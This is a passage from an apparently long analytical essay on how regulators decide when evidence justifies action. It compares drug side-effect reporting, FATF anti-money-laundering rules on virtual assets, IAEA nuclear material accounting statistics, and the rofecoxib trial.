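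The clots alone might not have stood out. If about ten people per million have such a clot each year, 6.8 million people would have two or three in any two weeks. The low platelet counts made the cases striking, because platelets help blood to clot and patients with these clots usually have plenty of them. A week earlier, the EMA had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology, and researchers had found antibodies that could explain it. There was no evidence from re-exposure, since people received only one dose.

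The agencies risked little by pausing, because they could reverse the step and the vaccine accounted for less than 5% of American doses. They also had a reason to publicise the cases at once, because heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Doctors and officials then searched for more cases, which brought the total to 15. On 23 April, ten days after the pause began, the agencies lifted it and added a warning. The rate was about seven per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and below one per million in older women.

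The CDC estimated that a million doses given to the younger women would prevent about 300 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19, and cause seven clotting cases. The estimate compared the vaccine with no vaccine. For a woman who could easily get one of the other two vaccines, the only benefit of taking the extra risk was the convenience of a single dose. The estimate was more relevant to people whom clinics might reach only once. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine largely to adults who could not or would not take another.

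So the pause responded to a real risk, but its effect on vaccination is harder to judge. Daily vaccinations in the United States began to fall at about the same time, but many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their doses.

### What case reports miss

Officials could calculate a rate for the vaccine because they knew how many doses clinics had given. Singh and Loke point out that case reports usually come without a denominator or a control group. The number of cases is uncertain too. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the typical study, doctors had left about 94% of side effects unreported. At that rate 50 reports would mean more than 800 cases, but publicity can increase reports without any change in the number of cases.

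Case reports work best when the harm is so rare that a few cases are hard to attribute to chance. Singh and Loke give the example of felbamate, an epilepsy drug. Doctors reported aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in patients taking it at several times the rate seen in past populations. In 1994 the FDA advised doctors to take most patients off the drug, but later allowed it to stay on sale with a boxed warning.

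A single case of a common illness gives no clue that a drug caused it. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug will see, on average, three heart attacks a year instead of two, and nothing about the third will point to the drug. The attacks can come at any time, stopping the drug does not undo them, and smoking or age could easily explain them. Yet across a million patients, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

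## Typologies collected from governments: money laundering through virtual assets

A money laundering case that a government sends to FATF involves much less guesswork than a doctor's report of a suspected side effect, because investigators have followed the money and a court has often convicted someone. One or two such cases can prove that a laundering method exists, but they give little idea of how much money moves that way, since they include only the launderers whom the police caught. FATF has to decide from this kind of evidence whether a new method calls for a new rule. One of the longest-running examples is virtual assets, FATF's term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens that people can trade or use for payment.

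### From cases to a standard

FATF usually starts work on a new laundering method in its Risks, Trends and Methods Group, where officials from finance ministries, police forces and other agencies compare what they are seeing. One or more countries lead a project and ask governments across FATF's network for cases. The project team sorts the cases by how the criminals moved the money and drafts a report describing the pattern.

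FATF (2026), in its seventh update on virtual assets, includes an example of the cases that typologies are drawn from. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up a network that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims of investment fraud. The network used a Hong Kong company and its bank accounts to look like a legitimate trading business. It collected money in cash, by bank transfer and in virtual assets, then moved the proceeds through exchange accounts held under different names. Other banks can use the case to look for accounts in unrelated names that receive money from many strangers and quickly pass it on.

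FATF calls such a clue a red-flag indicator. It helps a bank decide which customers to look at more closely, but it does not prove that any of them is a criminal. Most people who move money quickly between accounts are not laundering it, so a bank that treated one red flag as proof would mostly punish honest customers.

The report then goes to the Plenary. At the June 2026 Plenary, members approved reports on how terrorists raise money through social media and on underground banking, sent draft guidance on cross-border payments out for public comment, and amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). Guidance explains how to apply the existing Recommendations and creates no new duties. An amendment is the strongest of these steps, because members have committed to implement the Recommendations and FATF's assessors will check whether they have.

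A typology can also lead FATF to press a single country without changing its Recommendations. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad. Britain, which took over FATF's presidency in July 2026, made fraud and these compounds a priority. In October the Plenary again pressed Myanmar to deal with them, as FIN-FSA noted. In November FATF proposed new ways to disrupt the compounds, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026).

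None of these steps has a numerical threshold. FATF has not said how many cases, how much laundered money or how many affected countries would justify a report or a new rule. Because the Plenary decides by consensus, the evidence has to satisfy the most doubtful member, who need not say in advance what would be enough. FATF uses numbers to choose which countries' virtual-asset sectors to watch most closely. A country qualifies if it handles more than 0.25% of global trading or ranks among the top 30 for ownership and adoption. These figures measure market size, and FATF stresses that a country's inclusion does not indicate its level of risk.

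### Bitcoin and the new rule, 2009 to 2021

Bitcoin went live in January 2009. It let people send money over the internet without a bank, and at first it was worth almost nothing. In June 2011 journalists and two American senators drew attention to Silk Road, an online market where customers bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. FBI analysts warned in 2012 that criminals could use Bitcoin to launder money. In March 2013 the US Treasury's financial crime office told cryptocurrency exchanges that its existing rules for money transmitters applied to them. The FBI shut down Silk Road that October.

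FATF published its first report on the subject, *Virtual Currencies: Key Definitions and Potential AML/CFT Risks*, in June 2014. Much of it defined terms and distinguished currencies run by one company from decentralised ones like Bitcoin. Its only case evidence was three American law enforcement actions. One, against Silk Road, involved Bitcoin, and the other two concerned older digital currencies run by companies. The report inferred the rest of its argument from Bitcoin's design, in which users need not give their names, payments cross borders in minutes, and police have no central company to approach.

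Guidance followed in June 2015. It focused on exchanges, where people swap virtual currency for ordinary money, and explained how the existing Recommendations applied to them. Little new evidence had appeared in the preceding year, but the guidance was a small step because exchanges closely resemble currency dealers, which most countries already supervised, and governments remained free to ignore it.

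By 2018 there was more evidence of criminal use, and the market was much larger. Gangs had demanded bitcoin in large ransomware attacks. In July 2017 American prosecutors charged the operator of BTC-e, an exchange that they said had received more than $4 billion in bitcoin and served hackers and drug dealers. Bitcoin's total value was about $140 million at the end of 2012, and the total value of all cryptocurrencies briefly passed $800 billion in January 2018. In July 2018 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked FATF to clarify by October how its standards applied to virtual assets.

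FATF amended Recommendation 15 that October, under which countries were already expected to assess the risks of new technologies. The new text required countries to license or register virtual asset service providers, such as exchanges and custodians, and to supervise these companies for money laundering.

In June 2019 FATF adopted an Interpretive Note that spelled out the duties. The most disputed is the Travel Rule, which requires a provider sending virtual assets for a customer to pass on details of the sender and the recipient. FATF had required the same for banks' wire transfers since 2001, and the case for extending the rule to virtual assets depended more on that analogy than on evidence that it would catch launderers.

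FATF published its list of red flags for virtual assets in September 2020, more than a year after the Interpretive Note. The list drew on over 100 cases that governments had supplied since 2017. Members had probably seen many of these cases before they voted, but outsiders could not examine the collection until the rule was in place. Banks and exchanges therefore learned that they had to look for laundering before they received FATF's fullest advice on how to recognize it.

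The FATF Plenary of October 2021 finalised longer guidance, which clarified who counted as a provider and how to apply the Travel Rule. In a FATF review earlier that year, only 58 of 128 jurisdictions said they had implemented the standards, 52 by regulating providers and six by banning them, according to PAM Insight's *Majority of jurisdictions still yet to implement FATF standards on virtual assets*. Forkast reported that FATF also warned in the review that a jurisdiction that did nothing could become a "safe haven" for unregulated companies.

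In terms of the threshold rule, the probability that criminals would launder money through virtual assets was close to 100% from 2013 onwards. The loss from a miss was still uncertain. It depends on how much money criminals would launder this way and how much of it regulation would stop.

Typologies cannot supply either figure, and both have been hard to estimate from other sources. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, first estimated that crime made up 0.34% of transaction value in 2020. A year later it raised the estimate to 0.62% because it had linked more addresses to crimes. FATF tried to measure transfers that people make directly to each other without a provider, but tracing companies' data differed so much that it could not publish a definitive figure. In its 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers called them high risk, but only 31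 of 133 collected data on them.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

FATF's assessors grade each country's laws against Recommendation 15. By April 2026 they had graded 149 jurisdictions.

| Year | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 12 | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 |
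| 2026 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 |

The share of assessed jurisdictions that were at least largely compliant rose from about a quarter in 2022 to 35% in 2026, while the non-compliant share rose from 15% to 22%. The number of assessed jurisdictions almost tripled over that period, and FATF observes that those with less administrative capacity struggle most, so the figures reflect both real improvement and the addition of weaker countries.

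The Bahamas is the only jurisdiction to earn full marks on Recommendation 15, and it received that grade in 2022. That November FTX, a large exchange headquartered there, collapsed, and an American jury later convicted its founder of fraud. The grade was not necessarily wrong, because Recommendation 15 covers money laundering and does not protect customers' deposits. But the grade measured the country's laws, which are weak evidence of what companies do.

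FATF also surveys governments about their progress, which looks faster in the results than it is. The share of respondents that had assessed the risks of virtual assets rose from 76% in 2025 to 86% in 2026, but only because 18 fewer governments answered the question. The number that had done so was 124 in both years. The number that had licensed or registered a provider also stayed the same, at 76. Nobody has verified the answers, and some governments reported inspecting providers while saying that they had never licensed one. FATF's assessors are stricter, and found that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions had met or mostly met the requirement to assess the risk and act on what they found. Some of those grades are several years old, which may explain part of the gap.

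The Travel Rule has spread more clearly. In 2023, 35 of the 90 jurisdictions that answered had passed a law to apply it, and in 2026, 91 of 109 had. Of those 91, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any supervisory or enforcement action under the law. That is 60%, although the summary of FATF's update puts it at "almost half". Many of the laws are new, and supervisors often work with companies before punishing them. FATF accepts both explanations but still calls the gaps a serious concern.

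A supervisor may also have no authority over a provider that serves customers in its country. Recommendation 15 requires a country to license providers that are incorporated or located on its territory, but many sell to customers abroad. Some providers advise customers to disguise their location or give false information to get around local restrictions. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules (39 of 114) go beyond the standard by also licensing some foreign providers.

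When it released the update, FATF (2026) said that organised criminals were exploiting gaps in implementation to move billions. Its main example is a Cambodian financial group, Huione, which American authorities found had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. FATF's assessors had graded Cambodia non-compliant in 2021, so the case supports the claim. The Spanish case fits less well because that network's company and bank accounts were in Hong Kong, which reports having every element of the regime, including a Travel Rule law and enforcement action. Launderers use places with weak rules, but two cases cannot show how much laundering would stop if those places adopted strong ones.

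### Decentralised finance and the missing company

Recommendation 15 gives duties to companies. Decentralised finance (DeFi) lets people trade and lend virtual assets through software on a blockchain, sometimes with no company in between for a government to license, inspect or fine. Times of Oman's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* (2026) lists fraudsters, ransomware operators and professional launderers among those who exploit DeFi.

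FATF divides these arrangements into three kinds:

- Some have controllers whom an official can identify, and the standards apply to them.
- Others are centralised in practice, but the controllers are hard to find. The standards apply to these too.
- Truly decentralised arrangements have no controller. They fall outside the standards, although FATF considers them a significant risk and wants countries to find other ways to reduce it.

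The test is whether someone has control or sufficient influence over the arrangement, however it is described. An official might ask who can change the software, who sets the fees and who receives them. In *Latest Updates from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU) likewise tells the companies it supervises to look at actual governance and control.

Governments have hardly used the test. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions on DeFi in 2026, 44 said their measures covered it. Only four had imposed a licensing or registration requirement, two had licensed or registered an arrangement, and one had taken enforcement action. In all, 132 had not identified any arrangement on their territory that fell within the standards. Few may exist, but only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risk, so most had done little to look for them.

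The people behind an arrangement also have a reason to hide, because controllers whom a government can identify must pay for compliance while hidden rivals do not. A broader test would catch more controllers but would also cover programmers who wrote the code and no longer control it. FATF has kept the narrower scope and issued further guidance in July 2026 on how to find the controllers.

### Too slow, or too costly

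If the first credible report dates from June 2011, FATF took three years to publish its own report, four to issue guidance, more than seven to amend Recommendation 15 and eight to adopt the Interpretive Note. The United States applied its own rules to exchanges in March 2013, more than five years before the amendment, so at least one government thought the evidence was sufficient by then.

The early part of the delay is easy to defend. At the end of 2012, criminals could not have laundered large sums through bitcoin without buying a substantial part of the total supply, and a worldwide rule would have burdened many governments for little gain. The delay from 2014 to 2018 is harder to defend, because FATF had already described the threat and advised on it, and the market grew enormously while governments remained free to ignore the advice.

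Even so, governments have now taken longer to carry out the amendment than FATF took to adopt it. FATF's *Virtual Assets* page described implementation in 2023 as "relatively poor" and called for action "without further delay". A standard adopted in 2014 might have been neglected too, though the countries that complied would have started earlier. A low rating on Recommendation 15 alone does not put a country on the grey list, so a government with other problems has little reason to hurry.

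Industry critics argued that FATF was moving too fast. During FATF's 2019 consultation on the Travel Rule, Chainalysis warned that providers had no system for exchanging the required information and often could not tell whether a recipient used another provider or held the assets personally. It also predicted that heavy requirements would push customers towards services with no provider, where the police would see less. The objection was reasonable, although Chainalysis had an interest in where the activity took place because it sold its services to exchanges as well as to the police.

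Later events partly supported the critics. The technical obstacle was temporary, since companies did build systems to exchange the information. But a provider in a country that enforces the rule still has to deal with providers abroad that collect nothing. In 2023, when only 35 jurisdictions had passed a law implementing the rule, companies there bore its full cost for a fraction of the benefit. FATF agrees that the rule depends on consistent adoption worldwide and urges the remaining countries to adopt it quickly. Nobody knows whether the rule drove customers to services without a provider, because there are no reliable figures for direct transfers.

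The more serious objection is the burden on lawful users and poorer countries. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at an October 2026 summit put spending on compliance with financial crime rules in general at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Confiscations remain small by comparison, and nobody has measured how much crime the rules prevent. The summit's organiser, a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities, supports such rules, which gives the admission more weight. It also noted that legal uncertainty leads banks to drop customers they consider risky. In a poor country, those customers may have few other ways to receive money from relatives abroad.

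FATF can reply that its approach is meant to be risk-based, so that countries can apply lighter checks where the danger is low. In 2025 it also strengthened Recommendation 1, its general rule on risk, to support access to financial services. In June 2026 it admitted as an observer the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, and launched a group through which the heads of its regional bodies can advise on strategy. These changes may give poorer countries more influence over how the rules work, but they do not show whether the benefits of Recommendation 15 exceed its costs.

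FATF also allows countries to ban providers, and the share of surveyed governments with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban may attract a government with few trained supervisors, because passing one law looks easier than licensing and inspecting companies for years. FATF warns that an unenforced ban can create serious risks. It also deprives law-abiding people of a service that criminals may continue to use. FATF's assessors grade how well a country controls laundering and do not lower the grade for that loss. They have judged China and Egypt, which both ban providers, largely compliant.

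## Statistical alarms in drug reports and nuclear accounting

Case reports and typologies start with a person who notices something suspicious. A statistical alarm can reveal a pattern that no doctor or bank clerk would see, because it compares a total with the total expected if nothing were wrong. Drug regulators use such alarms to search millions of reports of suspected side effects. IAEA inspectors use them to judge whether a gap in a plant's plutonium records is measurement error or a sign that someone has removed material. Both must decide beforehand how large a discrepancy will set off the alarm.

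### Comparing reports with other reports

Reports of side effects come without a count of the people who took the drug, so analysts compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, and 12 of them, or 3%, mention liver failure. Of the 200,000 reports about other drugs, 600, or 0.3%, mention it. Dividing 3% by 0.3% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10.

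*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set out what became a common alarm rule, using Britain's database of suspected side effects. A drug and an illness set off the alarm if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the number of reports is from the number expected if the drug were like the others. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or higher about one time in 20. In the example, the expected number is about 1.2 and chi-squared is about 90. If only three of the 400 reports had mentioned liver failure, the ratio would still have been 2.5, but chi-squared would have been below 3, so it would have taken a fourth report to set off the alarm.

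Other rules are in use. A validation study in the EMA's catalogue also required three reports, but replaced the other two conditions with a requirement that the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval be above 1. In the example, that interval runs from about 5.7 to 17.6, so both rules raise the alarm. A ratio of 1.5 based on several hundred reports would set off the second rule but not the first. Some drugs are therefore flagged in one system and not in another, even though both have the same reports.

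An alarm of this kind only opens an inquiry, partly because the ratio can change when the risk does not. If patients sent in another 800 reports of mild nausea after taking the new drug, the 12 liver reports would be 1% of 1,200 and the ratio would fall to about 3.3, though the drug would be no safer for the liver. The new drug's ratio would also fall, from 10 to about 2.3, if a scandal over an old painkiller brought in 2,000 extra reports of liver failure with that drug.

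The illness a drug treats can also produce an alarm. People who take a medicine for hepatitis already have damaged livers, and some would have developed liver failure even if they had not taken it. Chance can produce alarms too. An analyst who checks a harmless drug against 500 illnesses should expect up to 11 of them to pass the chi-squared test in the direction of harm, although the other two conditions will remove some of these.

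For these reasons, the EMA's draft guideline on searching EudraVigilance calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" rather than a signal in the full sense, and staff still have to review the cases before the matter can go to the safety committee. One commenter on the draft wanted the EMA to go further and state very explicitly that a high ratio does not measure risk.

Evans and colleagues first tried the rule on British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 alarms. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The remaining 17%, or roughly 80 alarms, needed further evaluation. The known side effects show that the method finds real harms, but a regulator learns nothing new from them.

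### How many drug alarms are false

In statistics, a false alarm is a test result that signals a problem when there is none, whether or not anyone acts on it. Nobody knows what share of new drug alarms are false in this sense, because hardly anyone checks them later.

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 alarms that researchers had published in medical journals about suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. Other articles had cited the original papers a median of seven times, but none of the 56 reactions had a confirmatory study. In one case, a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, a later study that followed patients over time found no association with poor birth outcomes.

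For almost all of these alerts, nobody had found out whether they were genuine or false alarms. Some had been published less than two years before the June 2023 search, so follow-up studies may have been under way. But an earlier review by the same group, of 63 published case reports, found that 52 had received no detailed evaluation after almost six years and that controlled studies had supported only three.

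Published alarms are also likely to be worse than average, because anyone can download some of these databases, run hundreds of comparisons in an afternoon without a prior hypothesis, and write up the most striking results. Reviews of 100 such papers, cited by Loke and colleagues, found inconsistent methods, and causal language in the abstract or conclusion of 40%.

Two studies compared the ratios with better evidence and got different results. One took 125 side effects of six drugs, chosen at random, and found only a weak correlation between the ratios and the results of systematic reviews of trials. The other took 15 pairs of drugs and side effects on which European regulators had already acted, and found that the ratios agreed well with studies of patients. These findings are compatible because a ratio can be a fair guide to the size of an established risk but a poor guide to whether an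 unfamiliar one exists, which is the question regulators need help with.

Alarms that the FDA takes up have a better record, at least on paper. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the *BMJ*, traced all 603 potential signals that the FDA made public from its database between 2008 and 2019.

| What happened to the FDA's signals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by December 2021 | 413 of 603 | 68.5% |
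| Resolved signals that led to regulatory action | 322 of 413 | 78.0% |
| Resolved signals that led to a label change | 319 of 413 | 77.2% |
| Resolved signals that led to a public safety message | 59 of 413 | 14.3% |
| Resolved signals that led to no action | 91 of 413 | 22.0% |

The 78% is the share on which the FDA acted, not the base rate. Nearly all of those actions were label changes, which the agency can require on fairly weak evidence.

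The study checked the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 against published research. Of the 76 that the FDA had resolved, 57 had relevant research, and for 17 of those 57 at least one study supported the FDA's action. Sentinel, the FDA's system for finding side effects in insurance claims and health records, had assessed four of the signals, and none of its assessments supported the FDA's action.

The other 40 decisions may still have been right. About 70% of the publications were case reports, which could not have settled the matter, and the FDA may have relied on company data that outsiders never saw. According to the *BMJ* study, that is one possible explanation, and another is that the agency needed to investigate more thoroughly. Either way, outsiders can only place the FDA's false alarm rate somewhere between very low and about 70%.

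### What the IAEA has to detect

The IAEA sets how much missing nuclear material would matter before asking what counts as suspicious. Its current Safeguards Glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in less enriched material, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for losses in processing.

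Some critics consider them too generous. NPEC, a Washington research group on nuclear proliferation, cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, that a builder with low technical skill needs 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and a highly skilled one needs 3 kg. If the lower figure is right, a goal of 8 kg would let through enough for two bombs.

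The second goal is timeliness, meaning that an alarm should come before the missing material can be made into a bomb. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, one to three weeks to convert pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months to extract and convert plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set fixed targets based on these estimates: one month to detect a loss of fresh weapon-usable material, three months if the material was in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The current edition keeps the estimates but uses them more flexibly, to plan how often inspectors visit a given country.

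The remaining two goals concern errors. The detection probability is the chance of noticing a loss that has happened, and inspectors choose among levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics will indicate a loss when none has happened. Advisers to the agency recommended a limit of 5% in the 1970s, and the 2001 glossary kept it. The current edition gives 1% as an example.

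### Checking a sample of containers

The goals are within reach where the material sits in separate containers. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kg could empty five of them and leave the records unchanged. Inspectors do not have time to measure every can, so they measure a random sample. The glossary gives the number of cans to check as:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

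Here *N* is the number of cans, *D* is the number that the state would have to empty, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. With *N* = 100, *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.1, the fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, so *n* is 36.9, which inspectors round up to 37. The formula is a good approximation, since the exact chance that 37 random checks include at least one of the five empty cans is 90.7%.

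Lower levels of assurance take far fewer checks. A 50% chance of detection takes 13 and a 20% chance takes five. Even with five checks, a government that means to steal plutonium has to consider a one-in-five chance of exposure every time inspectors come.

The calculation assumes that measuring a falsified can always reveals the falsification. A cleverer thief would take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans instead of emptying five. Any sample would then contain short cans, but inspectors would have to detect that each was only 5% light. The IAEA therefore uses a quick radiation test on many cans and a slow, precise analysis on a few. Inspectors also add up the small differences between their measurements and the operator's across the whole store, since a hundred small shortfalls in the same direction are unlikely to be accidental.

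### Balancing the books of a large plant

Counting fails in a plant where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid or collects as powder. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, are the main case. There the operator keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with what is physically present. The difference has a name, material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

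A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,990 kg should have 110 kg left. If staff find 95 kg, 15 kg is unaccounted for, almost two significant quantities. For sealed items such as fuel assemblies, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, so a plant that handles liquids and powders almost never gets zero and sometimes finds more plutonium than its records show.

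The glossary's expected uncertainty for a year's balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1% of the material, a value dating from the 1970s. At that rate, Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a planned throughput of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, would have a typical error of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

From this one can calculate the smallest loss that the accounts will reliably reveal, assuming that the errors follow a normal curve. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm has to sit 1.645 typical errors above zero, at about 132 kg. If the true loss were exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push the figure below that line half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 errors higher, at 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the same multiplier.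 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the method in 1990 to calculate 246 kg for Rokkasho.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The alarm is only about 1.2 times as likely to sound when 8 kg, enough for a bomb, is missing as when nothing is, so it is very weak evidence of a loss, and silence is no stronger evidence that nothing is missing.

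The detectable loss falls only in proportion to the measurement error. At an error of 0.7% to 0.8%, which a former head of the Rokkasho safeguards project discussed in 2006, it would still be about 185 to 210 kg. At a 1% error, yearly accounts can meet the 8 kg goal only if the plant's throughput is about 240 kg or less.

Lyman argues that the 5% limit on false alarms is out of date. Since the attacks of September 2001, airline passengers have put up with frequent needless searches, and he thinks plutonium deserves at least as much caution. The argument has force, but a higher limit would help only modestly because the 80 kg error would remain. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would lower the detectable loss at Rokkasho only from 263 kg to about 200 kg. Even a 50% rate, which means a false alarm every second year on average, would leave it at 132 kg. Moving to the 1% in the current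 glossary would raise it to nearly 320 kg.

Needless alarms at a plutonium plant can also be expensive. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, whose accounts were 69 kg of plutonium short by 1994. The operator believed that powder had stuck inside the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. Its instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out that a bomb's worth was gone. Resolving the matter took until late 1996 and cost about $100 million in new equipment, after which the operator reported less than 10 kg missing. Kuperman and colleagues also warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore the system or switch it off.

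A leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant in north-west England, tested whether nuclear accounting could detect a real loss. In 2004 a pipe broke, and solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked out inside the plant. The plant's accountants were the first to notice, in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. The European inspectorate, Euratom, had access to the accounts and aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. Four years before, the operator and Euratom had jointly described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as fully operational. Nobody had stolen anything, but the accounts had failed to give timely warning of a loss more than twenty times the amount Euratom aimed to detect.

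Near-real-time accounting means balancing the books every week or so instead of once a year. In principle, this makes much smaller losses detectable. A fiftieth of Rokkasho's yearly flow is 160 kg, and the error on that is 1.6 kg, so the detectable loss falls to about 5 kg. But fifty tests a year at a 5% false alarm rate would give at least one false alarm in 92% of years. Tightening each weekly test to a 0.1% rate solves that problem but raises the detectable loss to just under 8 kg.

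That leaves out the plutonium still in the pipes and tanks. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate this plutonium with instruments while the plant runs. One such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6%. If the pipes held 100 kg, that error alone would be 6 kg.

Weekly tests would also miss a thief who took 160 grams a week, which is far below the alarm threshold. After a year the thief would have 8 kg. Adding up the weekly balances helps if their errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel and the detectable loss over the year would be about 37 kg. But if an instrument always reads 1% high, repeating the measurement does not cancel the error, and the limit is back at 263 kg.

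For a time the IAEA used a looser target for large plants, set at whatever loss their accounts could be expected to reveal. It later dropped that target. Lyman allows that this may have been an attempt to raise standards, but he suspects it also hid how poor the accounts were. An older study in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had concluded that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need some additional capability to meet the goals. In practice this has meant cameras, seals and short-notice inspections, which do not depend on weighing material.

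### A fixed alarm with and without a fixed target

Both systems set the alarm level before seeing the figures. A drug regulator that could choose the level afterwards could find a danger in any drug it disliked, or overlook one in a drug it had approved. A nuclear agency has even more reason to fix the level in advance, because its members include the states it inspects.

Only the IAEA also fixes the size of the harm that the alarm has to catch. We can therefore calculate that the yearly accounts at Rokkasho fall short of that standard by a factor of more than thirty. Drug regulators' alarms can't be checked this way, because the rule of three reports and a ratio of 2 doesn't specify how dangerous a drug it should detect, or how soon.

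One can still work out what such a promise would involve. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one user in 10,000, and doctors report 6% of cases, the typical figure in Hazell and Shakir's review. If 100,000 people take the drug in its first year, ten will have the reaction and the regulator can expect an average of 0.6 reports. The regulator would have about a 2% chance of receiving the three reports the rule requires. For a 90% chance, about 890,000 people would have to take the drug.

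The result depends heavily on the 6% reporting rate, which varies between drugs and illnesses and may well be higher for deaths. The IAEA can test a scale against a known weight to learn its error, but a regulator has no similar way to check how many doctors fail to report. That is a fair reason for not promising a detection rate. It is also a reason to be wary when a company cites the absence of an alarm as evidence that its drug is safe.

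## Trials that confirmed or overturned a drug warning

A randomised trial can settle whether a drug causes a suspected harm, which side-effect reports leave open. Chance decides who takes the drug, so a large enough difference between the groups must come from the treatment. But companies design most trials to show that a drug works, and a trial that easily detects pain relief may record only a few dozen heart attacks. Regulators therefore often have to act on trials that suggest a danger without proving it.

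### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, on 20 May 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. To test this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the usual long-term dose. Rofecoxib relieved the arthritis equally well and halved serious stomach damage, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But the rofecoxib group had 20 heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group. The paper Merck's investigators published in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20, though the FDA had the full figures.

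Because VIGOR had no placebo group, its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. A trial of celecoxib, a similar drug, had found no excess of heart attacks, but *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* points out that patients in that trial could take aspirin and that the comparison drugs were different.

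To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents about a third at best. Chance might have exaggerated a smaller effect. If naproxen prevents a third of heart attacks and rofecoxib is harmless, the rofecoxib group should have 1.5 times as many as the naproxen group. If rofecoxib also doubles the risk, it should have three times as many. The observed split of 20 heart attacks to 4 is about 13 times as probable if rofecoxib doubles the risk as it is if the drug is harmless. A regulator who had put the chance of a doubled risk at only 10% should have raised it to about 60%. That was enough to justify a prominent warning and a placebo-controlled trial. The case for a ban was weaker, because the drug did protect the stomach.

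The FDA's advisers discussed the result in February 2001. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that outside scientists urged the agency to seek further safety testing, but the FDA only had Merck add precautions to the label. The precautions appeared in April 2002, two years after Merck first reported the heart attacks. At the time, the FDA had no general power to order a safety trial of a drug already on sale, though it could have publicly pressed for one.

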